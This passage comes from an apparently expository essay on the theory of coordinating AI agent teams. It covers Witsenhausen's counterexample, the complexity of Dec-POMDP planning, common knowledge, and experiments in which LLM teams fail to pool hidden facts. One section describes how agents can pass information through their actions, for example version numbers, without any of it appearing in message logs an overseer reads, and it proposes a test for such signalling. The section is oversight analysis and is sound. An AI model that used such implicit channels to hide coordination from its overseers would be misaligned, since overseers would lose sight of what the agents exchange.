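Because the argument depends on extreme and therefore rare settings, the advantage of nonlinear rules can be tiny. Lu and Li searched numerically for better rules at 192 combinations of k and σ. They found none at the 86 points above the boundary, as the theorem requires, and improvements at only 39 of the 106 points below it. Telsang and colleagues computed rules for k = 1 and σ = 1 that looked linear, with a cost of about 0.42, and concluded that linear rules were optimal there. But k = 1 is below the boundary, which is about 1.57 for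 σ = 1, so a nonlinear rule must be better. The difference was too small for their calculation to show. An overseer who knows only that a team is below the boundary cannot tell whether nonlinear rules would cut the cost of linear ones by 80% or by a negligible fraction.

### Rules that are not tame

Lu and Li also proved that no optimal rule for agent 1 below the boundary is "tame", a term from mathematical logic. A function is tame if its graph can be defined in a system that contains ordinary arithmetic and in which every definable set of real numbers consists of finitely many points and intervals. Polynomials and exponentials are tame, and so is any rule made by joining finitely many such pieces, including the staircases in the table. The sine function over the whole number line is not tame because it crosses zero infinitely often.

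If a tame rule keeps x₁/x₀ within bounds, that ratio must approach a fixed value as x₀ grows. Under the optimal rule, the ratio keeps rising and falling without settling, as it would on an endless staircase whose steps widen in proportion to their distance from zero. Earlier work had shown that no rule made of finitely many straight pieces could be exactly optimal. The new result excludes all tame rules, a far wider class that includes neural networks of any fixed size built from the usual components.

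Tame rules can still perform arbitrarily close to the optimum. Lu and Li state that their theorem does not imply a performance gap between tame rules and the optimum, and an earlier result excludes one. *Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies* (Saldi, Yüksel and Linder, 2015) replaces the continuous observations and actions with finite grids and proves that the performance of the best rules on these grids approaches the optimum as the grids become finer. These rules are tame because they have finitely many flat steps.

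With enough computing power, the method is guaranteed to find a nearly optimal rule, but not quickly. Saldi and colleagues note that the computation typically grows at least exponentially with the number of grid points. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in the 1980s that discrete versions of the problem are NP-complete when the probabilities don't have to follow a bell curve.

### Teams that can also send messages

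One objection is that most agents can talk to each other. If agent 1 could tell agent 2 the value of x₀, it would not need to encode anything in the setting. Grover and colleagues accept this for a perfect channel. They cite Rotkowitz and Lall, who show that linear rules become optimal in this problem and in more general ones when the agents have a perfectly reliable, extremely fast link of unlimited capacity.

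A noisy channel does not have the same effect. Martins studied a version in which agent 1 can also send agent 2 a signal through such a channel, and found that nonlinear rules that ignore the channel can beat linear rules that use it, even when the channel is quite good. According to Grover and colleagues, this advantage can be arbitrarily large for any fixed channel quality.

Suppose σ = 500 and agent 1 sends a signal proportional to x₀, with 100 times the power of the channel's noise. Agent 2 can then estimate x₀ to within about 50 units. But its own reading of x₁ is already accurate to about one unit, so the message adds almost nothing. Agent 2 already has the leading digits that the linear message conveys, and the noise hides the last digits, which it lacks. To use the channel well, agent 1 would need a nonlinear code for its messages too.

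Language-model agents exchange text, which is closer to the perfect channel than to Witsenhausen's noisy one. Agent 1 could write out x₀ to six digits in a few tokens, and agent 2 would then gain little from signalling. The objection holds when agents know what is relevant and can state all of it briefly and exactly. It is weaker when agents have to condense a month of logs into a paragraph, when access rights stop them sharing the underlying data, or when they do not realise that a detail matters. Even then, a team has a reason to signal only if an action can carry the missing information without setting back the team's objective too much.

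Another objection concerns how the problem measures cost. Rotkowitz showed that linear rules are optimal under a certain worst-case measure instead of expected cost, and the control theorist John Doyle asked whether the counterexample was then relevant at all. Grover and colleagues reply that under this measure the team must prepare for arbitrary noise, while engineers usually know roughly how large the noise can be. They argue that if the team knows only a limit on the noise's size, staircase rules can again beat linear ones by any factor, even in the worst case.

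### Oversight when actions carry information

In Witsenhausen's problem a log of messages would be empty, yet agent 2 learns x₁ almost perfectly under the two-position rule. To understand how, an overseer would need both a record of the settings and knowledge of agent 1's rule, since they could learn little from a setting of +5 without knowing that −5 was the only alternative. This can happen without either agent hiding anything, because signalling through actions can be the best way to do the task.

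Signalling can also make good actions look like mistakes. If x₀ is 1, the two-position rule tells agent 1 to move the setting to 5. This move adds 0.64 to the team's cost and puts the machine five times as far from its target. An overseer who judged that step on its own would probably mark it as an error, and might forbid agents to move a setting away from its target. That ban would prevent the team from using the two-position rule, even though its cost is less than half that of the best linear rules.

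Something similar could happen in the online shop. Suppose B gives its code a new major version number only when the code depends on the format of the database, and C has learned to hold back such versions during a conversion. C then gets a warning from the version number, even though B never sends it a message about the database. If the engineer told B to number all versions in plain sequence to keep the records tidy, C would lose the warning and might deploy too early. The message log would look the same before and after the change.

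These results describe what the best rules look like, but do not establish that language-model agents find or use such rules. An overseer can still test for signalling by altering a feature of the first agent's work that should not matter, such as a version number, and checking whether the second agent behaves differently.

How much a simple rule worsens performance depends on the kind of simplicity required. In the standard case, requiring agent 1 to respond in proportion to what it sees raises the cost from about 0.167 to 0.96. Limiting agent 1's rule to seven gently sloping steps, whose positions are easy to write down, raises the cost by less than 1%.

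## How hard it is to compute a good team policy

Witsenhausen's two agents each act only once, but teams of AI agents usually act many times, and every step adds observations that their later actions can depend on. Computer scientists model such teams as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, or Dec-POMDPs. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) defined this model in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* and proved that no fast algorithm can find the best joint policy for every team it describes.

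### The parts of a Dec-POMDP

A Dec-POMDP has nine parts, ⟨n, S, A, P, O, Z, R, T, b₀⟩.

| Part | Meaning | In the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of agents | Three: A, B and C |
| S | Possible states of the world | Every combination of fault, description, code and progress of the database conversion |
| A | Actions open to each agent | A can write, B can edit, C can deploy, and each can wait |
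| P | Probability of each next state, given the current state and all the agents' actions | The chance that an edit repairs the checkout |
| O | Observations each agent can receive | Logs for A; the description, code and test results for B; test results, servers and database for C |
| Z | Probability of each combination of observations, given the latest actions and the new state | The chance that all tests pass although the code rejects some cards |
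| R | The team's reward for one step, given the state and the actions | Payments completed in that hour |
| T | Horizon, the number of steps | 24 hours |
| b₀ | Probability of each initial state | The engineer's estimate of which faults are likely |

The next state may depend only on the current state and the latest actions, so a state has to include everything that matters for the future. The model needs no separate component for messages, because when A writes a description, the text becomes part of the state and B observes it. The agents do not see the rewards as they arrive. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) explains that a reward could reveal something about the state, and that the model should include everything an agent can learn in its observations. In the shop, only the engineer sees the payment figures.

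A planner who knows all nine parts works out a joint policy before the run and gives each agent its rule, which maps every sequence of observations the agent might receive to an action. The planner wants the highest expected total reward,

V = E[R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T)],

where s_t is the state at step t and a_t is the combination of the agents' actions. The rules need no random choices, since at least one of the best joint policies is always deterministic. During the run, each agent knows the whole joint policy but only its own observations and actions.

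### Why a belief about the state is not enough

An agent that works alone can condense its past into a belief, which is the probability of each state given everything the agent has seen and done. After action a and observation o, its new belief in state s′ is proportional to

Z(o | a, s′) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s),

where b is the old belief and the sum runs over all the states s that might have come before. Two histories that lead to the same belief call for the same plan, so the agent can forget which of them occurred.

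This does not carry over to teams, as a standard test problem called Dec-Tiger illustrates. Two agents face two doors, with a tiger behind one and a treasure behind the other, and both arrangements are equally likely. At each step, each agent can open the left door, open the right door or listen. An agent that listens hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. If both agents open the same door together, the team earns more from the treasure or loses less to the tiger than if only one opens it. The agents cannot talk or see each other act.

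Suppose both agents have listened twice and agent 1 heard the tiger on the left both times. It now believes with probability 97% that the tiger is there, the same as it would after five sounds from the left and three from the right. A lone agent could choose its next action from that probability alone. But agent 1 also has to predict what agent 2 will do, and there is a 70% chance that agent 2 heard the left twice, a 26% chance that it heard each side once, and a 4% chance that it heard the right twice. Agent 1's best action depends on which action agent 2's rule assigns to each case, and the best rule for agent 2 depends in turn on agent 1's rule.

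Similarly, C in the shop can see how much of the database conversion is complete, but to decide well whether to deploy, it also has to estimate what B found in the code.

If the planner fixes the other agents' rules, an agent can treat their histories as part of the hidden state and plan as if it were alone. But the number of possible hidden states grows quickly. With two possible observations per step, a single teammate has about a million possible histories after 20 steps. Improving one agent's rule at a time may also stop at a joint policy that is only person-by-person optimal, meaning that no agent can improve it by changing its own rule, though changing several rules together might.

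If the planner fixes none of the agents' rules, each agent needs a belief about the others' beliefs, which include beliefs about its own, and so on without end. Seuken and Zilberstein (2005) reviewed models built on such nested beliefs in *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents*. They noted that nobody had yet proposed a compact summary that could replace a team member's full history.

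### Counting the policies

Without such a summary, a rule has to cover every history separately. In Dec-Tiger, a one-step plan is one of three actions. A two-step plan consists of a first action and a one-step plan for each of the two possible observations, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 plans. A three-step plan consists of a first action and a two-step plan for each observation, which gives 3 × 27² = 2,187 plans. For four steps, there are 3 × 2,187² = 14,348,907 plans.

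In general, an agent with |A| actions and |O| observations has

|A|^((|O|^T − 1)/(|O| − 1))

deterministic rules for T steps. The exponent is the number of histories after which the agent has to act. With two observations and four steps this is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15, and 3¹⁵ is again 14,348,907.

| Steps | Histories per agent | Rules per agent | Joint policies for two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
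| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 |
| 4 | 15 | 14,348,907 | about 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | 31 | about 6 × 10¹⁴ | about 4 × 10²⁹ |

A computer that evaluated a billion joint policies per second would need about two and a half days for four steps and 12 trillion years for five.

The number of possible policies does not by itself explain why teams are harder to plan for than single agents. A single planner that received both agents' observations and chose both actions would have far more policies than the team. With nine combinations of actions and four combinations of observations per step, it would have about 10⁸¹ policies for four steps. But it would not have to compare whole policies. It could start with the last step, find the best pair of actions for each history, and work backwards. There are fewer than 50,000 histories of actions and observations, so this would take about 430,000 comparisons.

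The team cannot divide the problem this way. Agent 1 must act the same way in all situations that look the same to it, whatever agent 2 has heard. An action that suits one of these situations may be bad in another, so the planner cannot choose an action for each one separately.

### The step from one agent to two

To place such problems in complexity classes, theorists turn them into yes-or-no questions by asking whether any policy reaches a given expected reward.

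The easiest case is a single agent that always sees the state. The planner works back from the last step and picks the best action for each state. According to *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026), the number of operations grows with the fourth power of K if there are K states, K actions and K steps. For K = 100, that is 100 million operations, which take a tenth of a second at a billion per second.

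A single agent that sees only part of the state has to consider histories, and their number grows exponentially with the horizon. But the planner can work through the tree of possible histories one branch at a time and reuse the same memory for each, so the problem is in PSPACE. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that it is PSPACE-complete.

With a second agent, the problem becomes NEXP-complete. It is in NEXP because someone could write out a joint policy as an exponentially long table, with an entry for every history, and calculate its expected reward in exponential time. This argument requires the horizon to be smaller than the number of states, but allowing longer horizons cannot make the general problem easier.

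| Decision makers | What they see | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | The state | Complete for P |
| One agent | Part of the state | Complete for PSPACE |
| Two or more agents | Different parts that together reveal the state | Complete for NEXP |
| Two or more agents | Different parts that together may not reveal it | Complete for NEXP |

In the third case, the agents' combined observations reveal the full state. If the agents could freely share their observations at every step, they could plan like a single agent that sees the state, so the problem is harder than the single-agent one only because the information is divided among them.

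### The proof by tiling

To show that the team problem is among the hardest in NEXP, Bernstein and colleagues started from a puzzle already known to be NEXP-complete. The puzzle specifies a square board with n cells on each side, a set of tile types, and lists of which types may lie next to each other horizontally and vertically. The corner cell (0, 0) must hold type 0. The task is to decide whether the whole board can be filled without breaking a rule. The puzzle is hard because a short description can specify a huge board. A 101-digit binary number is enough to specify a board with 2¹⁰⁰ cells on each side, so writing down a solution can take time exponential in the length of the description.

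The proof turns any such puzzle into a planning problem for two agents. In this problem, part of the environment acts like an examiner who questions the agents in separate rooms and has only a very small notebook, which is part of the state.

1. **Select.** For each agent, the examiner chooses at random one position in the binary address of a cell and the digit that will stand there, and notes both. Each agent sees the note about the other's address but not the one about its own.
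2. **Generate.** The examiner reads each agent the address of a random cell, digit by digit. The addresses agree with the notes, and the examiner forgets all the other digits.
3. **Query.** Each agent names a tile type for its cell, and the examiner writes down both answers.
4. **Echo.** Each agent repeats its address digit by digit. The examiner checks the digit in the notes and works out from the rest whether the two cells are identical, adjacent or neither.
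5. **Test.** If the cells are identical, the two tile types must match. If they are adjacent, the types must be allowed next to each other. If both cells are the corner, both types must be 0.

Every mistake has a penalty of 1 and there are no positive rewards, so the best possible expected total is zero. A team achieves this only if it has no chance of making a mistake.

On a four-by-four board, for example, suppose agent 1 receives column 1, row 1 and names type 0, and agent 2 receives column 2, row 1 and names type 1. The echoes show that agent 2's cell is directly to the right of agent 1's. The rules allow type 1 to the right of type 0, so the team gets no penalty.

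The notebook has to be small because the planning problem can be at most polynomially larger than the description of the puzzle, and a state for every pair of cells would make it exponentially larger. The examiner therefore forgets the addresses and asks for them again, but only after the agents have committed to their tiles. The whole examination takes 12 steps for the four-by-four board and 404 steps for the board with 2¹⁰⁰ cells on each side.

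If the puzzle has a solution, the agents can get an expected reward of zero by agreeing on a solution in advance, answering every question from it and repeating their addresses truthfully.

The harder part is proving that a team with an expected reward of zero must be using a solution to the puzzle. Both agents in such a team have to echo their addresses honestly, because neither knows which digit of its own address the examiner noted, and any digit it changed might be the noted one.

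The two agents' answers must also describe a single board. Suppose agent 1 has seen only one digit of agent 2's address, and it matches the digit in the same position of its own address. Then agent 1 can't rule out that both agents have the same cell. If they would name different types for that cell, the examiner would sometimes catch them. So whenever an agent's digits match in this way, its answer can depend only on the cell, and both agents must give the same answer for it.

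Finally, that board must obey the rules. Two adjacent cells always share at least one digit. For example, horizontal neighbours are in the same row. The examiner may therefore ask about any two adjacent cells while each agent sees a matching digit, so a forbidden pair of tiles would risk a penalty.

So a joint policy with an expected reward of zero exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast algorithm for computing team policies would also solve every such puzzle quickly, which is impossible.

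The proof depends on the agents being in separate rooms. If both agents saw both addresses, they could answer each question with two tile types that fit each other, and could use a different board every time. Because each sees only its own address, they need a single board on which the tiles in all the cells fit together.

### Near-optimal policies and endless tasks

A simple policy can almost pass the examination. If both agents echo honestly and always name type 0, they can get a penalty only when their two cells are adjacent. On the board with 2¹⁰⁰ cells on each side, the chance that the cells are adjacent is about 1 in 10⁶⁰, so the agents' expected reward is extremely close to the best possible. The tiling proof therefore leaves open whether a planner could always find a nearly optimal policy quickly.

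Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein (2003), in *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems*, showed that guaranteeing a close approximation to the best policy for every Dec-POMDP is also NEXP-hard. They compared teams to multi-prover protocols, in which a questioner tests a claim by putting random questions to several provers who cannot confer. Theorists can design the questions so that the provers always pass if the claim is true and almost always fail if it is false. The best achievable score is then either perfect or very poor, so even a rough estimate of it would show whether the claim is true.

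If a task has no last step, no algorithm can correctly determine in every case whether a policy can reach a given reward, so the problem is undecidable. Madani and colleagues proved this for single agents in 1999. It also holds for teams, because adding a second agent that affects nothing turns a single-agent task into a team task. Planners often give later rewards less weight, which lets them ignore very distant steps with little loss.

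### What the bound means for an overseer

NEXP is provably larger than P, so the bound for teams does not depend on any unproved assumption. It applies to every algorithm, so neither faster computers nor a more capable AI planner can overturn it.

Stronger claims need an assumption. Most theorists believe that NEXP is larger than EXP, the class of questions that an algorithm can answer in exponential time. If so, the hardest team problems take more than exponential time. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, adds that no fast method can turn every Dec-POMDP into a single-agent problem of similar size unless PSPACE, EXP and NEXP are all the same class. Exact translations exist, but they can produce exponentially larger problems.

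These are worst-case results, and few jobs resemble the worst case, so they do not show that a given team must be hard to plan for. Some classes of teams are easier, such as those in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) whose members' actions do not affect what happens to the others or what they see. But an overseer who relies on this has to know that the team belongs to an easier class, or at least have evidence from similar teams. Having few agents is not enough, since the general problem is already NEXP-complete with two.

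An overseer may also accept a policy that is good enough. At the shop, a ban on deploying during a database conversion takes a minute to write and prevents the accident, even if a cleverer rule would allow some safe deployments that the ban blocks. If the engineer wants 99% of payments to succeed and trial runs suggest that the team achieves this, it does not matter how far the policy is from optimal.

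The bound matters more when a team misses its target. The engineer then has to decide whether to keep improving the instructions or conclude that none would work unless the agents get more information. This depends on whether any joint policy reaches the target reward, which is an NEXP-complete question. Finding such a policy would answer it, but even a hundred failed attempts would not prove that none exists, and no fast method can answer the question for all teams.

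The theorem assumes that the planner has a complete model, with every state and probability listed. Nobody has such a model of a software company, because the possible versions of the shop's code alone would make the list of states impossibly long. Engineers therefore adjust instructions by trial and error instead of computing a policy, and the theorem does not measure how difficult trial and error is. Garrido-Merchán warns against confusing planning with a known model and learning from trial runs, but points out that they are connected. If a problem is hard to plan for with a known model, more data from trial runs cannot remove that difficulty.

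### How well current solvers do

Programs for solving Dec-POMDPs do far better on standard test problems than the number of policies would suggest. For 100 steps of Dec-Tiger, the number of possible policies for one agent has about 6 × 10²⁹ digits. Solvers still find nearly optimal policies by grouping similar histories or by using only the last few observations. An earlier method kept only a few candidate plans at each step. *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs* (Seuken, 2012) found that this method did "surprisingly well" given the problem's complexity.

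*Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) presents a solver whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model. Each agent has a small memory, with two possible settings for example, and a rule for choosing its action and next memory setting from its current observation and memory. The solver improves one agent's rule at a time and stops when no change to one agent's rule at a single step would help. This condition is even weaker than person-by-person optimality.

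Two additions help it avoid poor stopping points. The first mixes each new rule with the old one instead of replacing it, so the team keeps trying a range of actions. The second gives high rewards extra weight at first, then gradually reduces that weight to nothing. In one of the paper's examples, two agents earn 2 if both choose the first option and 6 if both choose the second, but lose 10 if their choices differ. If agent 2 chooses the first option 90% of the time, agent 1 can expect 0.8 from the first option and −8.4 from the second. Ordinary improvement therefore leads both agents to the first option. With enough extra weight on the reward of 6, agent 1 switches to the second option and agent 2 follows.

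Sinha and colleagues compared their solver with two leading ones that use longer histories:

| Test problem | Steps | Better of the two earlier solvers | New solver, two memory settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 10 | 15.18 | 13.76 |
| Dec-Tiger | 100 | 170.91 | 120.30 |
| Recycling robots | 1,000 | 3,078.02 | 3,077.63 |
| Box pushing | 50 | 1,209.80 | 1,192.46 |
| Mars rovers | 100 | 249.92 | 252.63 |

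The new solver beats or nearly matches the earlier ones on three of the four problems, but falls 30% short on the longest version of Dec-Tiger. Without its two additions, it scores −200 there, the same as if both agents listened at every step and never opened a door. The earlier solvers found their policies faster, although Sinha and colleagues caution that looking back only three or four observations may not work in general.

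The size of a problem was a poor guide to its difficulty. Box pushing and Mars rovers have far more possible policies than Dec-Tiger, but agents without memory do almost as well on them as agents with some. In Dec-Tiger, which has only two states, agents without memory score −123 over 100 steps, while agents with two memory settings score 120 and agents with four score 152. Sinha and colleagues conclude that researchers should also judge a problem by how much its agents need to remember, and that the field needs test problems that require more memory.

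These results support the worst-case objection, but they do not guarantee an overseer that a solver will find a good team policy. The polynomial-time solver is guaranteed to find only a local optimum. Its users can see that it fell short on Dec-Tiger because other solvers had scored higher, but a team with a new job has no such scores for comparison.

### Teams of identical copies

If all the agents are copies of one model, each copy could predict what the others would do by working out what it would do in their place, so one might expect the problem to disappear.

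However, agents in a Dec-POMDP already have this advantage, since every agent knows the whole joint policy. In Dec-Tiger, agent 1 knows from agent 2's rule what agent 2 will do after each possible pair of sounds, but it doesn't know which pair agent 2 has heard. The probability that agent 2 heard the left twice is still 70%, whether agent 2 is a copy of agent 1 or a stranger with a known rule.

The tiling proof also shows that planning for teams of identical copies is NEXP-hard. When the puzzle has a solution, both agents can use the same rule, which is to look up their own cell on the agreed board. Limiting the planner to such teams therefore would not change the answer to any of the puzzles.

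Being identical can even be a disadvantage. Seuken and Zilberstein describe two agents that share a channel that carries only one message at a time. If both send at once, the messages collide and neither gets through. Two copies with the same deterministic rule and the same observations always make the same choice, so they either collide or both stay silent. An overseer can prevent this by giving the copies different instructions, such as having one send only on odd steps and the other only on even steps. But then a copy with nothing to send wastes its turn while the other waits, because neither can see whether the other has a message.

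## How much sharing information helps

The agents in the tiling proof cannot talk to each other, but most AI agents can. A natural response to the hardness results is to have agents tell each other everything. Pynadath and Tambe worked out how much this simplifies planning.

### Free and complete communication

Their model adds a round of messages to every step of a Dec-POMDP. Each agent receives its observation, sends a message to all the others, reads theirs, and then acts. Messages arrive instantly and without errors, and every agent knows this. Each agent also remembers everything it has seen and read. The team's reward is the reward for its actions minus a penalty for its messages.

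If sending messages carries no penalty, no policy beats the best policy in which every agent reports its full observation at every step. Under another policy, agents might stay silent, summarise or lie. An agent that has received everyone's observations can work out what each agent would have said and done under that policy, and then take the action it would have taken itself. A team that reports everything can therefore copy the other policy's actions exactly, and may be able to improve on them.

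Once every agent has the same history, the planner can treat the team as a single agent that receives all the observations and chooses all the actions. The problem is then PSPACE-complete instead of NEXP-complete, or P-complete if the combined observations reveal the state.

For example, if the agents in Dec-Tiger tell each other every sound they hear, an agent that has heard the tiger on the left twice no longer has to guess what its teammate has heard. The tiger is on the left with probability 99.9% if the teammate also heard it there twice, 97% if the teammate heard it once on each side, and 50% if the teammate heard it on the right twice. Both agents calculate the same probability, so the planner only has to choose a pair of actions for each probability.

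| What the agents observe | No messages | Messages that may have a cost | Free messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the state | P | P | P |
| Their observations together reveal the state | NEXP | NEXP | P |
| Their observations together may not reveal it | NEXP | NEXP | PSPACE |
| Nothing | NP | NP | NP |

Each problem is complete for its class. An easier planning problem does not mean a better team. The blind agents in the last row are easier to plan for than agents with separate observations, but they usually earn less reward.

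Even a polynomial-time method may be impractical, because its running time grows with the number of states and the number of combined observations. If ten agents each have ten possible observations, there are 10 billion combinations at every step.

### Messages that have a cost

If sending messages can carry a penalty, the general problem is NEXP-complete again, because the problem becomes an ordinary Dec-POMDP when the penalty is so high that no team would ever send a message. The easier results still hold when reporting everything is the best policy despite the penalty.

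Otherwise, each agent has to decide from its own observations whether a report is worth sending, which depends on what the others would do without it. Silence also becomes informative. If B knows that A reports dates only when they look unusual, B can infer from a description without a date that A saw nothing odd. The planner therefore has to choose A's rule for reporting and B's rule for interpreting silence together, and this kind of joint choice is what made the original problem hard.

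For language-model agents, most of the work of sharing information is reading it. Suppose 1,000 agents each collect 100,000 tokens of observations. If they share everything, each agent has to read 100 million tokens, and an agent with a context of a million tokens can hold only 1% of that at a time. Three agents with short notes can realistically share everything, but larger teams have to select and summarise.

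### Levels of shared knowledge

The assumption that messages always arrive, and that everyone knows this, is also important. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, distinguish several levels at which a group can know a fact:

1. **Distributed knowledge:** someone who knew everything the members know would know the fact.
2. **Someone knows it.**
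3. **Everyone knows it.**
4. **Everyone knows that everyone knows it**, and so on, with one more "everyone knows" at each further level.
5. **Common knowledge:** all these levels hold at once.

Before the shop's failure, the team had distributed knowledge that the new code would reject most cards, but no single agent knew it. If each agent had sent C a full report, the fact would have risen to the second level, which was all C needed to hold back the deployment.

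Some tasks need a higher level. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with a puzzle about children who can see mud on each other's foreheads but not on their own. Suppose Alice and Bob are both muddy, and their father repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both know that at least one child is muddy, but Alice cannot tell whether Bob knows it, since he might be the only muddy one. Without further information, neither can ever answer yes. If the father first announces to both that at least one child is muddy, they both answer no to his first question and yes to his second. Alice learns from Bob's "no" that he can see mud on her, because otherwise he would have known that he was the muddy one.

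The father announced nothing about the mud that the children did not already know. The announcement helped because each child saw the other hear it, and it would have been useless if he had told each child privately. Similarly, an overseer who privately sends every agent the same instruction gives them less information than one who also tells them that the others received it.

### Two generals and an unreliable messenger

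Common knowledge is very hard to create by sending messages. In a puzzle that Jim Gray introduced in 1978, two generals camp on opposite hills with an enemy between them. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They have no plan yet and can communicate only through a messenger, who may be captured.

General A proposes to General B that they attack at dawn. A will not attack without knowing that the proposal arrived, so B sends a confirmation. But B does not know whether the confirmation arrived, so A has to confirm receiving it. Each delivered message adds one level of "everyone knows", and no finite number of messages adds every level.

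Halpern and Moses prove that no other scheme works either. Suppose a scheme guarantees that the generals never attack alone, and they attack after some number of delivered messages. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so would also attack if it had been lost. The other general would then attack without having received it, because the generals always attack together. The last message was therefore unnecessary. The same argument removes each earlier message until none are left. B would then attack without ever having heard of a plan, which is absurd.

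Lecture notes from the University of Washington state the general theorem that if a fact is common knowledge at any point in a run over an unreliable channel, it was already common knowledge at the start. Timing is also an obstacle. According to Halpern and Moses, agents can gain common knowledge only in systems that support exactly simultaneous actions, which practical networks cannot guarantee.

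### Guarantees that remain possible

The theorem rules out certainty, but a team can still coordinate with high probability. Suppose two agents have to switch file formats at midnight and the channel loses 10% of messages independently. If agent 1 sends the instruction six times and then switches regardless, and agent 2 switches if it receives at least one copy, the chance that they fail to switch together is one in a million.

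The same is true of planning. If a run needs 1,000 messages and the channel loses one in a million, all the messages arrive in at least 99.9% of runs. A policy designed for a perfect channel will then do almost as well on the real one, unless the rare failures are catastrophic.

A team also may not need to act at exactly the same moment. Halpern and Moses define weaker forms of common knowledge in which everyone learns a fact eventually or within a fixed time, and many real systems can achieve these. An overseer can often redesign a task so that one of these weaker forms is enough. For example, if both agents accept either format during the changeover, it does not matter if one switches a minute after the other.

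The theorem does not apply to information that every agent has from the start. Halpern and Moses compare such information to the meaning of a red light, which is common knowledge among licensed drivers. In a team of AI agents, the standing instructions can be common knowledge in the same way if the overseer gives everyone the same text and the text states that everyone has it.

Shared memory can also help. If each agent knows exactly what is in a memory they all share, all the levels coincide. A shared task log comes close to this only if the agents read it, and an agent that read it an hour ago cannot rely on others having seen the same version.

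### How much communication agreement requires

Agents that only need similar estimates can exchange summaries instead of all their observations. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asked how much communication this takes for N agents, some of them human, and M objectives. The agents start with different information, and possibly with different prior probabilities. For each objective, they exchange messages until any two agents' estimates differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ. Nayebi's lower bound is that, in the worst case, the number of bits they need is at least a constant times

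M · N² · log(1/ε).

In the hard case behind this bound, each agent has a random whole number between 1 and 2ⁿ, and the agents have to estimate the sum of their numbers divided by 2ⁿ⁺¹. If one agent sends another t bits about its number, their estimates agree with probability at most 2ε · 2ᵗ. They therefore need

t ≥ log₂((1 − δ) / 2ε).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 5.6 bits. Nayebi adds this up over all pairs of agents and all objectives. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so with 100 objectives the total is about 25,000 bits, or roughly a page of text. Language-model agents exchange that much in seconds. The bound becomes a serious obstacle only when there are extremely many objectives or agents, for example if people specify a separate objective for each of a vast number of situations.

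The factor N² can overstate how much communication is needed, because one message can serve several pairs. In the hard case, nine of the ten agents could send their rounded numbers to the tenth, which would add them up and send the total back to each of them. This takes 18 messages, each slightly longer than the minimum for a pair, and the number of messages grows in proportion to N, not N².

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, derived a stronger bound for agents whose beliefs change only gradually with each message and who first construct a common prior in a particular way. Under some further conditions on what they know at the start, the bound is

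M · N² · (D·ν + log(1/ε)),

where D is the smallest number of states for any objective and ν measures how far apart the agents' priors are. With large D, this can be a great deal of communication. By contrast, Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that two agents who already have a common prior can reach approximate agreement with a number of messages that does not depend on the number of states. An overseer can therefore save communication by giving agents the same background assumptions before they start.

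Nayebi assumes honest agents with unlimited computing power who know what information each other agent could have. Real agents lack these advantages, so Nayebi argues that agreement can only be harder for them. For agents with limited computing power, the time Nayebi's method may need grows exponentially with D. But these are worst-case results, and typical tasks may need much less communication.

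The bounds also concern agreement rather than accuracy. Four agents who all favour the wrong job candidate already agree, so they need no further messages to satisfy Nayebi's condition.

### Teams that agree too early

Language-model teams often fail in this way. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a test built from 65 decisions. The facts that all the agents share favour a wrong option, and the facts that would correct this are divided among them, as in Anthropic's experiment with job candidates. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

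In one task, four agents have to choose where to evacuate people. All of them know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, while West City and East Town seem well prepared. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two know that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town and that a huge fire has stopped it. Together, these facts show that the driveway to North Hill is the only safe route.

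Across 15 models, teams chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. People showed a similar gap on three of the tasks. Their accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% for people who had every fact.

To find the cause, Li and colleagues forced each agent to state everything it knew in the first round. On 18 tasks, this raised accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 teams and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash teams. The agents could evidently use the facts once they had them, but had failed to bring them up. Instructing agents to share everything was much less effective, with GPT-4.1 teams reaching 46.7% on three tasks.

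Longer discussions and larger groups did not solve the problem. GPT-4.1 teams did best with 15 rounds of discussion, at 23.3%, and fell to 13.3% with 20. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, although Li and colleagues had only a few tasks for most group sizes. *Consilience* (2026) concludes that a system has to control the discussion as it develops by deciding when to ask for missing evidence, challenge a claim or stop.

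Even a simple fixed procedure helps a lot. Li and colleagues had each agent spend two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and voted. This raised accuracy on the 18 tasks to 80% for GPT-4.1 and 73% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though the agents weren't told that their information differed.

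These models were from 2025. Newer ones can do much better, as Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's experiment, but the other models in that experiment still did poorly.

### Finding the facts as well as sharing them

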